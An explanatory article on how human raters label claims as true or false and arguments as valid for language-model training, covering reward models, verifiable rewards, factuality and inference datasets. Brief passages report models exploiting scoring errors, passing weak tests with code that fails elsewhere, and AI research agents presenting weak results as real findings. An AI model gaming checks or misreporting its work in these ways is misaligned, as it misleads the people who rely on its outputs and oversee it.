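# Human labels for truth and logical validity in AI training

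## What truth and validity labels are and why AI training uses them

A truth label is a person's recorded judgement that a claim is true or false. A validity label is a person's recorded judgement that an argument's conclusion does or does not follow from its premises. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, collect these labels to train and test their models. The people who make the judgements are called raters, and they may be paid crowd workers or subject specialists. An item is the thing a rater judges, which can be a claim, an inference, a proof, or an argument together with an objection to it.

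Truth and validity come apart easily, as this argument shows:

1. All mammals live on land.
2. Whales are mammals.
3. So whales live on land.

The first premise is false and so is the conclusion, yet the reasoning has no fault. If both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. The course notes *Philosophy 112* contain an example of the opposite kind:

1. Some ducks are birds.
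2. No birds are mammals.
3. So no ducks are mammals.

Every line here is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The first premise covers only some ducks. If other ducks were mammals, both premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false.

### Five things "good" can mean

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls an argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The whale argument is therefore valid but unsound, and the duck argument is neither valid nor sound. Only single sentences, not whole arguments, can be true. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Basic Logic Terminology* warns that truth, validity and soundness are easy to confuse.

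Knowing which lines of an argument are true usually doesn't help a rater judge whether it is valid. The one exception, according to a logic textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, an Australian publisher of open textbooks, is that an argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. Every other combination occurs in both valid and invalid arguments. A rater who checks only the facts can therefore catch only this kind of invalid argument, which does not include the duck argument.

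Many arguments are meant to make their conclusion likely rather than guarantee it. For example, almost all mice have tails, and Minnie is a mouse, so Minnie (probably) has a tail. The CAUL OER Collective uses this example to introduce inductive strength, the counterpart of validity for such arguments. An argument is strong if its premises, when true, make the conclusion likely. Achieving the Dream's *Arguments*, another teaching text, calls a strong argument cogent if its premises are in fact true. No argument of this type is valid, and a rater who marks one down for that is applying the wrong standard. According to the encyclopedia, an argument is deductive if its author intends the premises to guarantee the conclusion, so a rater has to work out the author's intention before choosing a standard and giving any label.

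Persuasiveness is the degree to which a text moves its readers towards the conclusion, so unlike truth and validity, it depends on the audience. The duck argument may well persuade people because they already believe its conclusion, while a long, sound argument may persuade nobody if its conclusion is unwelcome.

| What the rater may be asking | Whales | Ducks | Minnie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the conclusion true? | No | Yes | Probably |
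| Is the argument valid? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it sound? | No | No | No |
| Do the premises, if true, make the conclusion likely? | They guarantee it | Depends on what else one knows about ducks | Yes |
| Does it convince me? | Hardly | Quite possibly | Probably |

A rater asked only "Is this argument good?" could defend either yes or no for all three. Two raters may agree about every fact and every inference but give opposite answers, or both answer yes with different questions in mind. A model trained on these answers learns from an unknown mixture of the five.

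### Four uses of a label

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine which word is likely to come next. Training uses labels in several ways.

The simplest method is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a question and a good answer, then adjust the model to make that answer more likely. A rater may write the answer or pick the best of several that a model wrote. For the duck argument, the answer could be "invalid", with a sentence about the ducks that the first premise leaves out.

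Labels can also train a second model to rate responses in place of people. *RubricHub* (2026) traces the early and still familiar version of this method to work from 2022, in which people compared the quality of responses and developers trained a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model scores new responses, and those scores guide the training of the main model. A judge model is a language model that rates items. It may also have learned from human labels, or it may just follow written instructions. With these models, developers can extend a few thousand human judgements to millions of responses that no person will read.

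A label can serve as the reward itself in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A person could score every attempt, but this soon becomes too expensive. Alternatively, developers can store a label in advance and ask the model to judge the same item. If raters have marked the duck argument invalid and the model answers "invalid", it earns the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which deals with document search in financial services, treats expert time as too scarce for the amount of feedback that reinforcement learning normally needs. It therefore spends a small, fixed amount of that time on a rubric, meaning written instructions on what each score means, and combines the rubric with automatic measures of how well the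 search worked.

Finally, developers can use labels to test a model. They keep some labelled items out of training and compare the model's answers with the raters'. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of expert-rated philosophical arguments this way.

The damage a wrong label does depends on how it is used. In imitation, the model copies the mistake. A reward model may extend it to thousands of similar items. Reinforcement learning is even more vulnerable to systematic scoring mistakes, because the model tries many answers and learns to repeat those that score well, so it can learn to exploit the mistakes. In a test key, a wrong label causes a right answer to be marked wrong, and the developers may conclude that a good model is bad.

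### Where a program can do the rater's job

Human labels are slow and costly, and developers avoid them where they can. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists the areas where a program can check an answer. Software can run code against a set of tests. It can verify algebra symbolically, or check a formal proof line by line in a system such as Lean. It can look up a fact in a database, or see who won a game. Training on such checks goes by the name of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and its aim fits on one line:

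maximise E[verify(y, y\*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's answer, y\* is the stored correct one, and "verify" returns a high score if the check succeeds. E is the average over many questions and attempts. The second term, KL, measures how far the model π has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The formula is attractive because it uses no reward model, so there is no learned scorer whose errors the model can exploit. The model can still pass a check without being right, for example by writing code that passes a weak set of tests but fails on all other inputs.

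A check on the final answer also rewards a true conclusion however the model reached it, which is the problem the duck argument illustrates. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps which a right-or-wrong reward would miss. It also covers work in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-scored open questions beat training on either alone. Judgements of reasoning are therefore useful even in mathematics, unless the whole proof is in a form that a computer can check.

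Philosophy, strategy and long-range forecasting lack such checks. A philosophical thesis rarely predicts an event that would settle it. A strategist sees how the chosen plan turned out, but never how the rejected one would have. Short-range forecasts can supply plenty of training data, but a forecast about 2060 can't be checked in time to train anything now. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) compares building technology with understanding the world. Building technology usually offers better empirical feedback, allows more precise mathematical models and divides into more specialised parts. Understanding the world relies on messy evidence from many fields, and political bias more often gets in the way. Forethought notes exceptions to all of these differences. In one of its examples, it is easier to tell whether someone has developed a powerful technology than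 whether they have correctly forecast that releasing it will cause an irreversible catastrophe.

People, as well as machines, can grade checkable work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they apply to human contestants. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that this went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was. The judges used marking practices that the competition had refined over decades. People can grade very well when they share a standard, and open-ended work is harder to grade because they often share much less of one.

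### How large the gap is

Models are much stronger on tasks whose answers are easy to check. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered the classic reasoning test largely obsolete because models were scoring near the maximum. Such tests have text-only questions, easily graded answers and tasks that take an expert a few hours. Six months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

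Part of their evidence is an experiment all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the web by itself. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors then marked the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They spent less than half of the usage budget. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

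Two papers is a small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the text, and they had their own preferred answer to the question. A second run on one of the papers, with a different company's model, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures are unlikely to come from a quirk of one system.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view in a different way. Its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026, as quoted by Cooper and colleagues, found that agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts. It also cited accounts that agents were exceptionally strong on "hill-climbable" problems, where one can try many approaches with little effort and immediately see which ones help. In November, METR added tasks that require judgement to its regular measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated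 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of their multiple-choice questions on decision theory. But when rating arguments, some of them also about decision theory, the best models scored well below what the researchers think is attainable. This suggests that having an answer key helps, though multiple-choice questions may simply be easier.

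The gap seems well supported, but it is harder to establish that it is growing. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay difficult to pin down. Missing feedback may not be the cause of the gap, since open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and vaguer. Still, Cooper and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, and these tasks supply little of either. If they are right, careful human labels are one of the few ways to supply more.

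### Raters err, and careful raters disagree

The first difficulty is that raters make mistakes. A tired rater may accept the duck argument because nothing in it looks false, or give a weak objection a high mark because it is written confidently. Forethought notes that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true, and a carelessly worded label measures only persuasion. In coding or arithmetic, developers can catch such mistakes by comparing labels with the ground truth, an answer they can establish without the raters, but for a philosophical argument they can mostly compare labels only with those of other raters.

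Raters also disagree with one another. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the two committees reached opposite verdicts on about a quarter of the papers, and roughly half of those that got in would have failed a repeat of the process. Overwork and poor matching of reviewers to papers surely explain some of that disagreement. But Cooper and colleagues had specialists follow a detailed rubric, and they still estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100 against the human ratings, because the human ratings are noisy.

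They base that estimate on how closely their raters agreed, so it cannot distinguish one person's slip from a considered difference of opinion. More raters or a second look will remove many slips, but if competent people have thought hard about whether an objection succeeds and remain evenly split, asking a hundred more only measures the split more precisely. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct, since five raters who all accept the duck argument agree perfectly.

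## Labelling factual claims as true or false

Raters disagree even about factual claims, which should be the easiest to label because raters can look things up. This is often because they interpret the claim differently, assume it refers to different dates or accept different sources. A good procedure settles these points before anyone labels the claim true or false.

### From a sentence to its labels

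Suppose a language model writes this:

> An ambulance in Japan, which you call on 119, normally costs money, most tourists get the number wrong, and the charge is a disgrace.

No single label fits, so the first step is to split the sentence into claims. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, keep a claim only if it makes sense by itself, is specific enough to check, contains one assertion and preserves the original meaning. This usually takes some rewriting. As Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, nobody can check a claim that "the film" had a certain director without knowing which film. The ambulance sentence yields four claims:

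| Claim | Label | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The number for an ambulance in Japan is 119. | True | Official sources give this number |
| Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. | False | The service was free on 15 February 2026 |
| Most tourists in Japan get the ambulance number wrong. | Unsupported | The rater finds no evidence either way |
| The charge for an ambulance is a disgrace. | Not checkable | It is a value judgement |

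The claim about the fee is a real example from a model's answer in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), where raters marked it false. The last claim is hard to label because it also assumes that there is a charge. A rater could reasonably label it false, so the instructions need to specify which label takes priority.

A correct label can become wrong when the facts change. For example, if the claim that Japan charges a particular fee is labelled "false" and Japan introduces that fee next year, an undated label will no longer be correct. Niwa and colleagues therefore attach a reference date to every label in their dataset, JSFactCheckBench, where the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

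Raters also need to see the same evidence. Niwa and colleagues drew up a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities and newspapers, but left out two fact-checking sites that might give away the verdict. For each claim, they showed all three raters the same pages, up to a maximum of ten. This removes one cause of disagreement, but it also means that "unsupported" only means unsupported by those pages. The raters gave that label to 29% of claims. Nearly all of these came with pages to read, but a wider search might have settled some of them.

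Distinguishing false claims from unsupported ones needs particular care. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) advises raters to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information", even though Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. It also tells them not to use their own knowledge of the world. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) allows more common sense. If someone claims that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence shows that 33% had been by 31 January, a rater may reason that the claim is unlikely to be true.

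Wilde and colleagues have raters mark a claim "false" only if it is clearly contradicted, and "true" otherwise. A claim with no evidence for or against it is therefore "true" in their dataset, "not enough information" in Niwa and colleagues', and "unsupported" in a third, *DeepFact*, which gives the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts. A developer who pools these datasets without converting the labels will train a model on three incompatible rules.

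Finally, the rater records the page and passage that decided the label and, if the claim is false, which words are wrong. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also archive each page, because web pages disappear. The record lets anyone who later doubts a label find out whether it came from a bad source, a careless reading or a different rule.

### Three standards of truth

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if many astrologers agree with it. Thorne and colleagues judge a claim only by whether Wikipedia supports it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard closer to expert consensus. It checks claims in AI-written research reports against the wider scientific literature, because the source a report cites may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

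The same claim can get a different label under each standard. For example, a rater in 1940 might use an atlas to check the claim that the continents have moved over geological time. By the standard of literal truth, the claim is true. By the document standard, the label is "not enough information", because the atlas doesn't cover the history of the coastlines. By expert consensus, the claim is false, because most geologists at the time rejected continental drift.

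But the rater in 1940 had no way to apply the first standard. Except in simple cases, people can't compare a claim directly with the world, so they rely on documents and experts. Lin and colleagues' own answer key cites published sources, often Wikipedia. Literal truth is better understood as the aim of labelling, which raters pursue by relying on documents and consensus.

The document standard is the easiest to apply consistently, and it suits a model that summarises a given text. Expert consensus is a better guide to what is true. A model trained on consensus labels will mostly learn truths, but where the experts are wrong, training will reward it for repeating their mistake. A partial remedy is to store "most geologists reject this" separately from "this is false". The first label remains correct for the date it was made, even if the geologists later change their minds.

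### How the main datasets did it

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one answer each. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presented a cleaned, smaller version. The table gives each team's agreement figure, if it reported one. Kappa and alpha both measure agreement beyond chance, with 0 being what guessing would produce and 1 being perfect agreement.

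| Dataset | Items | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018) | 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia | Kappa 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA (2021) | 817 questions | Outsiders differed from the key on 6–7% |
| AVeriTeC (2023) | 4,568 claims from fact-checkers | Kappa 0.62 or 0.50, depending on the formula |
| SimpleQA (2024) | 4,326 questions | A third rater matched the key on 94.4% |
| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | 1,000 questions | The researchers reviewed the questions themselves |
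| JSFactCheckBench (2026) | 1,913 claims from models' answers | 94% on 50 relabelled claims |
| NewsBench (2026) | About 300 test claims from models' answers | Alpha 0.39 |

For FEVER, raters turned Wikipedia sentences into short claims and then altered them, for instance by negating them or swapping one person for another. In a separate step, raters labelled the claims without knowing which sentence each came from, and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples and found only four wrong labels, though more had incomplete evidence. This is a good record, but the task was artificial because the claims came from the same encyclopedia that the raters checked them against.

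TruthfulQA is a set of questions about things many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions and the answer key, and they also rated the models' answers. They gave each answer a truth score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that it is true. "No comment" counts as truthful, so they scored informativeness separately. Outsiders disagreed with them in 6–7% of cases, and they suspect that some of these disagreements were due to the outsiders' errors.

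The multiple-choice version had a more serious fault. Several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a model could rule them out without knowing anything about the subject. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple tricks of this kind could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one true and one false answer, matched in length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the old options, but the evidence is weak because random guessing scores 50% on the new version and only about 22% on the old one.

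The revision is still flawed because its true and false answers differ in style. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that picks out the true answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, using only six features of style, such as length and hedging. The most useful feature is negation, which opens 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones. The researchers also trained a classifier built on the small model Llama-3.2-3B on the original pairs, then tested it on new pairs in which the false answers had the style typical of true ones. It was right 26.7% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%. After the researchers removed the most lopsided pairs, leaving 476 of 790, the figure rose to 45.0%. Even when every label is correct, a model can learn to judge by style instead of truth if true and false items differ in style.

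Other multiple-choice tests share this weakness with TruthfulQA. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular tests by looking at the answer choices alone. It recommends having the model write its own answer, which a second model compares with the reference answer.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues took claims that people had actually made from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. One rater extracted the claim and filled in missing context. A second turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them mainly from web pages published before the claim, and gave a provisional verdict. A third saw only the claim with these questions and answers, and gave a verdict with a written justification. If the two verdicts differed, new raters repeated the second and third steps, and if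 the new verdicts also differed, the team discarded the claim. Besides the usual labels, raters could choose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers claims that are technically true but misleading.

The agreement figures for AVeriTeC come from a second labelling of 100 claims already in the dataset. They exclude claims the team had discarded, so agreement on everything fact-checkers write about is probably lower. The dataset also leans towards false claims, because fact-checkers seek them out. Of the 500 claims for developing and tuning systems, 61% are labelled "refuted". A program that always gave that answer would therefore beat GPT-4o without evidence, which scored 53.2% in *ClaimCheck* (2025). HerO, which consults evidence, reached 75.2% in the same comparison.

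SimpleQA avoids most of these difficulties by asking only questions with a single answer that will not change. For example, a question has to ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, rather than where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right answers to the second. Two raters had to reach the same answer independently. Wei and colleagues then examined the cases where a third rater's answer differed from the answer key, and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources contradicted each other.

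Haas and colleagues removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also dropped questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages, balanced the topics, and set an acceptable range for numerical answers. At several steps they preferred questions that leading models had got wrong. This keeps the test hard, but it also favours questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. That may be one reason why their check for conflicting sources removed 12% of the remaining questions, though the check also caught ambiguous ones. The short-question part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) was built in a similar way, using answers from Wikipedia to questions about facts that are stable or tied to a date.

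The two 2026 datasets in the table again cover longer chatbot answers. In JSFactCheckBench, a rater who finds evidence overrides colleagues who found none, and a majority decides when the evidence conflicts. The people who relabelled the claims received the passage that the first raters had used, so the 94% agreement measures how consistently people read the evidence, not whether they would have found it.

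NewsBench's raters, who had fact-checking experience, did their own searches and agreed much less. Their written reasons showed that they mostly accepted the same facts but differed in how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one item claimed that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Judging it depends on how many states count as "most" and how openly they must say it. A clearer rule could raise agreement on such an item even if raters learned nothing new about the UN.

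### Handing the search to a model

Checking claims for JSFactCheckBench cost about $7.50 each, or over $80 for an average answer of eleven claims. SAFE, a method from 2024, uses a language model with web search to do all the checking. The model splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs several Google searches per fact and decides whether the results support the fact. Zhao and colleagues put the cost at about 50 cents per answer.

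How well such a model matches human raters depends partly on what the raters may read. In FActScore, an earlier method, raters had to work from preset Wikipedia pages. An actor's page may not name the director of a film he appeared in, so a rater confined to it will mark a true claim about the director as unsupported. A model that finds the film's page and marks the claim as supported will then appear to be wrong. Comparing SAFE with such labels therefore measures the effect of using different evidence as much as the difference between human and machine judgment.

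Zhao and colleagues removed this problem by giving three raters full access to the internet. The raters judged 786 facts from biographies, with a kappa of 0.77. SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5% of the facts, and FActScore's automatic checker, which reads one Wikipedia page, agreed on 70.0%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which tries Wikipedia first and then makes one web search, agreed on 89.3%. These figures measure agreement with three people, who may make the same mistakes. Most facts in biographies are also easy to look up.

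SAFE did badly on specialist material. Huang and colleagues tested it on sentences from research reports, and it labelled 55.9% of them correctly. About 60% of the sentences were supported, so answering "supported" every time would have scored higher. The evidence for these sentences is often scattered through whole papers, but SAFE reads short search excerpts and tends to answer "unsupported" when it finds no evidence there.

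People found the material hard too. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known labels among the items. The specialists labelled 60.8% of these claims correctly. About four in five contained a planted error, so the score mostly reflects how often the specialists noticed one, and is a weaker guide to how they would label ordinary claims. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly strong AI checkers over three rounds, changing a label only if the AI's case was better. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Part of this gain may come from seeing the same claims again. But the specialists weren't simply deferring to the AI, since they rejected its wrong verdicts far more often than they were misled by them.

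Wilde and colleagues reviewed over 200 claims that their AI judge had marked false and their experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was open to real doubt. The most promising approach may be to have a model search and propose a verdict, and have a person decide.

Using automated factuality checks as a training score can reward models for true claims that have nothing to do with the question, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found. Excluding these claims lowered precision, the share of claims that counted as supported, by 4 to 15 percentage points for methods that produce long answers. Switching the evidence source or the judge model also changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did. A factuality score therefore means little unless developers report which evidence source and judge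 model they used.

### Who should judge an AI's statements

In all of this work, research teams set their own standards, and developers face no penalty if their models don't meet them. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes public standards of truthfulness and institutions to judge whether AI systems meet them. Systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. A system could therefore get a hard question wrong without violating the standards. Judges also wouldn't need to establish what a system believes, which they would have to do to show that it had lied.

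The obvious objection is that such an institution would have great power over what counts as true. A government or company that controlled it could have unwelcome truths labelled false, and AI systems everywhere would then repeat the official version. Much of this control lies in the choice of sources, so it need not be blatant. Niwa and colleagues accept Japanese government domains as evidence, which is reasonable for claims about ambulance fees but would be less so for claims about the government's own misconduct.

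Supporters can reply that somebody makes these decisions anyway, at present mainly developers, who choose sources and raters largely in private. A public institution could publish its evidence, confine itself to clear cases and hear appeals. There could also be several such institutions, so that none has final authority. Huang and colleagues' dataset already works a little like this, since anyone with better evidence can challenge a label.

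This reply is convincing for ambulance fees but less so for continental drift. In 1940, several independent institutions would have consulted the same geologists and reached the same wrong conclusion. Much would then depend on whether the standard allowed an AI system to disagree with the experts if it gave its reasons and stated its uncertainty.

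## Labelling short arguments as valid or invalid

A rater can look up a fact but not whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so the label on an argument depends heavily on the question the rater is asked. Suppose Ana walks into the office with a dripping umbrella, and a colleague concludes that it is raining. If the question is whether the conclusion must be true when the premise is, the correct answer is "no", because Ana may have rinsed the umbrella under a tap. The correct answer is "yes" if the question is whether people would normally infer it. A bare "yes" or "no" in a dataset therefore means little unless the instructions specify the question.

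There is also more than one strict standard for validity. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal from semantic entailment. An inference is formally valid if the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, whatever the non-logical words mean. "Tom is tall and thin, so Tom is thin" is formally valid, and would still be if "thin" meant "asleep". Premises semantically entail a conclusion if, given the ordinary meanings of the words, the conclusion is true in every possible situation where the premises are.

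| Inference | Follows from its form alone | Follows given what the words mean | Most readers would infer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is tall and thin, so Tom is thin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom is thin, so Tom is not overweight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's umbrella is dripping, so it is raining | No | No | Yes |

### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

The large human-labelled datasets of inferences use something close to the loosest standard. They grew out of a series of research competitions that began in 2005. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) quotes the original definition, under which a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. Raters could assume common knowledge, such as that a country's president is one of its citizens. An inference only had to be very probable, so the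 umbrella inference would probably have passed.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions using "what you know about the world". One had to be definitely true of the photo (labelled "entailment"), one possibly true ("neutral") and one definitely false ("contradiction"). For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", respectively.

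Of the three labels, "entailment" is the closest to "valid". The other two both mean that the conclusion doesn't follow, and "contradiction" also means that the premise rules out the conclusion.

Even these labels need a convention about what the sentences refer to. If one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and another describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues chose photo captions largely because a worker can assume that both sentences describe the same scene.

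Four more raters labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and a label needed three of the five votes to become official. All five agreed on 58.3% of the pairs, and 2% had no majority label. Kappa was 0.70 overall but only 0.60 for "neutral". Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in how people read a sentence.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, extended the method to ten kinds of text, from government reports to telephone calls. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and almost the same rate of unanimity, 58.2%. They describe an entailed sentence as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true, and "appropriate" can be read loosely. For example, one pair asks whether "I am a lacto-vegetarian" entails that the speaker enjoys cheese too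 much to give up dairy. Three of the four raters who checked the pair chose "neutral" and one chose "entailment". The fourth rater may have been judging what a reader would guess about someone who gives up meat but still eats dairy.

In *Beyond Recognising Entailment*, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2024) complain that the field has no standard definition of entailment, which makes it hard to compare methods trained on different datasets. The problem is worse for a developer who wants validity labels, because renaming "entailment" as "valid" would teach a model that whatever people readily infer must be true.

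### From an English argument to a solver

A strict label takes more work. Consider this short argument about free will:

1. Events before my birth caused me to raise my arm.
2. So I did not raise my arm freely.

As written, the argument is invalid because no premise connects causes with freedom, although most readers can see the intended point. A careful labelling procedure would have the following steps.

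1. **State the argument.** The rater writes each premise and the conclusion as a separate sentence.
2. **Supply what is missing.** Here the rater might add "Nobody acts freely if events before their birth caused the action."
3. **Translate it into formal logic.** Let C(x) mean that events before the agent's birth caused action x, let F(x) mean that x was free, and let a be my raising my arm. The stated premise is C(a), the added one is ∀x (C(x) → ¬F(x)), and the conclusion is ¬F(a). The symbols read "for every x", "if … then" and "not".
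4. **Run a solver.** This is a program that looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. It can do so by adding F(a), the denial of the conclusion, and checking whether everything fits together. Without the added premise it does, since an action could be both caused and free. With the added premise, C(a) implies ¬F(a), which contradicts F(a).
5. **Check the translation.** A person compares every formula with its English sentence, which the solver cannot do because it only receives the formulas.

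The argument is therefore invalid as written but valid with the added premise, and a dataset should store both labels and the premise. Many philosophers, called compatibilists, think that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it. Compatibilists and their opponents should give the same two labels. They disagree about whether the added premise is true, which should be recorded in a separate label.

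*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset built in much this way, with 487 short stories, each a set of premises, and about 1,430 conclusions to judge. One story lists the six types of wild turkey, and in it Tom is a wild turkey but not any of the first five types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is labelled "true", "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is labelled "false", and "Joey is a wild turkey" is labelled "unknown". Despite their names, these are validity labels, since "true" means that the premises guarantee the conclusion and "false" means that they guarantee its opposite.

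The writers were students and researchers with training in formal logic. For some stories they started from a random Wikipedia page, and for others they filled in a template that chained several valid syllogisms. Reviewers then removed ambiguities, such as whether "A or B" allows both, and added common knowledge that the logic needed, such as that being family is mutual. Finally, a solver checked the formulas and the labels. The work took 980 hours, or roughly 40 minutes per conclusion.

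Mistakes can still occur when the English is translated into formulas. One FOLIO story says that employees who are good at managing their time are efficient, that efficient employees perform better than others, and that employees who perform better have more opportunities for promotion. It also says that James doesn't have more opportunities. The stored label for "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is "false". But no premise says that James is an employee. If he is retired, he could do both without making any premise false, so the right label for the English text is "unknown". GPT-4 gave that answer, and Schoelkopf and colleagues counted it as an error. Presumably the formulas treat everyone in the story as an employee, in which case the solver's answer is right for the formulas but wrong for the English.

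FOLIO also had people label the test conclusions without a solver. Computer science students who knew formal logic got 95.98% right, while high school and community college students got 61.82%. Always answering "true" would have scored 38.5%. The two groups also differed in general education, so training in logic may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to rule out using untrained crowd workers to label items this long.

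### Choosing the hidden premise

Supplying premises is the step that takes the most judgment. Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) starts from this old objection. Raters who may add any premise can therefore label every argument valid, but they will label most ordinary prose invalid if they may not add premises at all.

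There is usually a choice of premises between these extremes. The person who made the free will argument may have assumed that nobody acts freely unless they could have done otherwise. This principle is more familiar than the one added above, but the argument then also needs the premise that people can't do otherwise when events before their birth caused the action. A compatibilist might accept one of these premises and deny the other, so the choice affects what people can disagree about.

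Betz, a philosopher who trains language models to analyse arguments, explains in *Argunauts* why such choices have no agreed correct answers. A reconstruction of an argument should be faithful to the text but also logically correct and plausible. These aims usually conflict, because authors often write something less defensible than what a charitable reader would attribute to them. Betz has taught critical thinking for more than 20 years and thinks that students and scholars, himself included, are bad at evaluating arguments. He therefore doubts that collecting human feedback at scale would necessarily help, and plans to rely on synthetic examples and tools such as theorem provers.

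His pessimism seems right about reconstruction but not about the final label, because once the premises and their translation are fixed, the chosen logic determines whether the conclusion follows. This suggests using scarce expert time for reconstruction and leaving the final label to a solver wherever the argument can be formalised.

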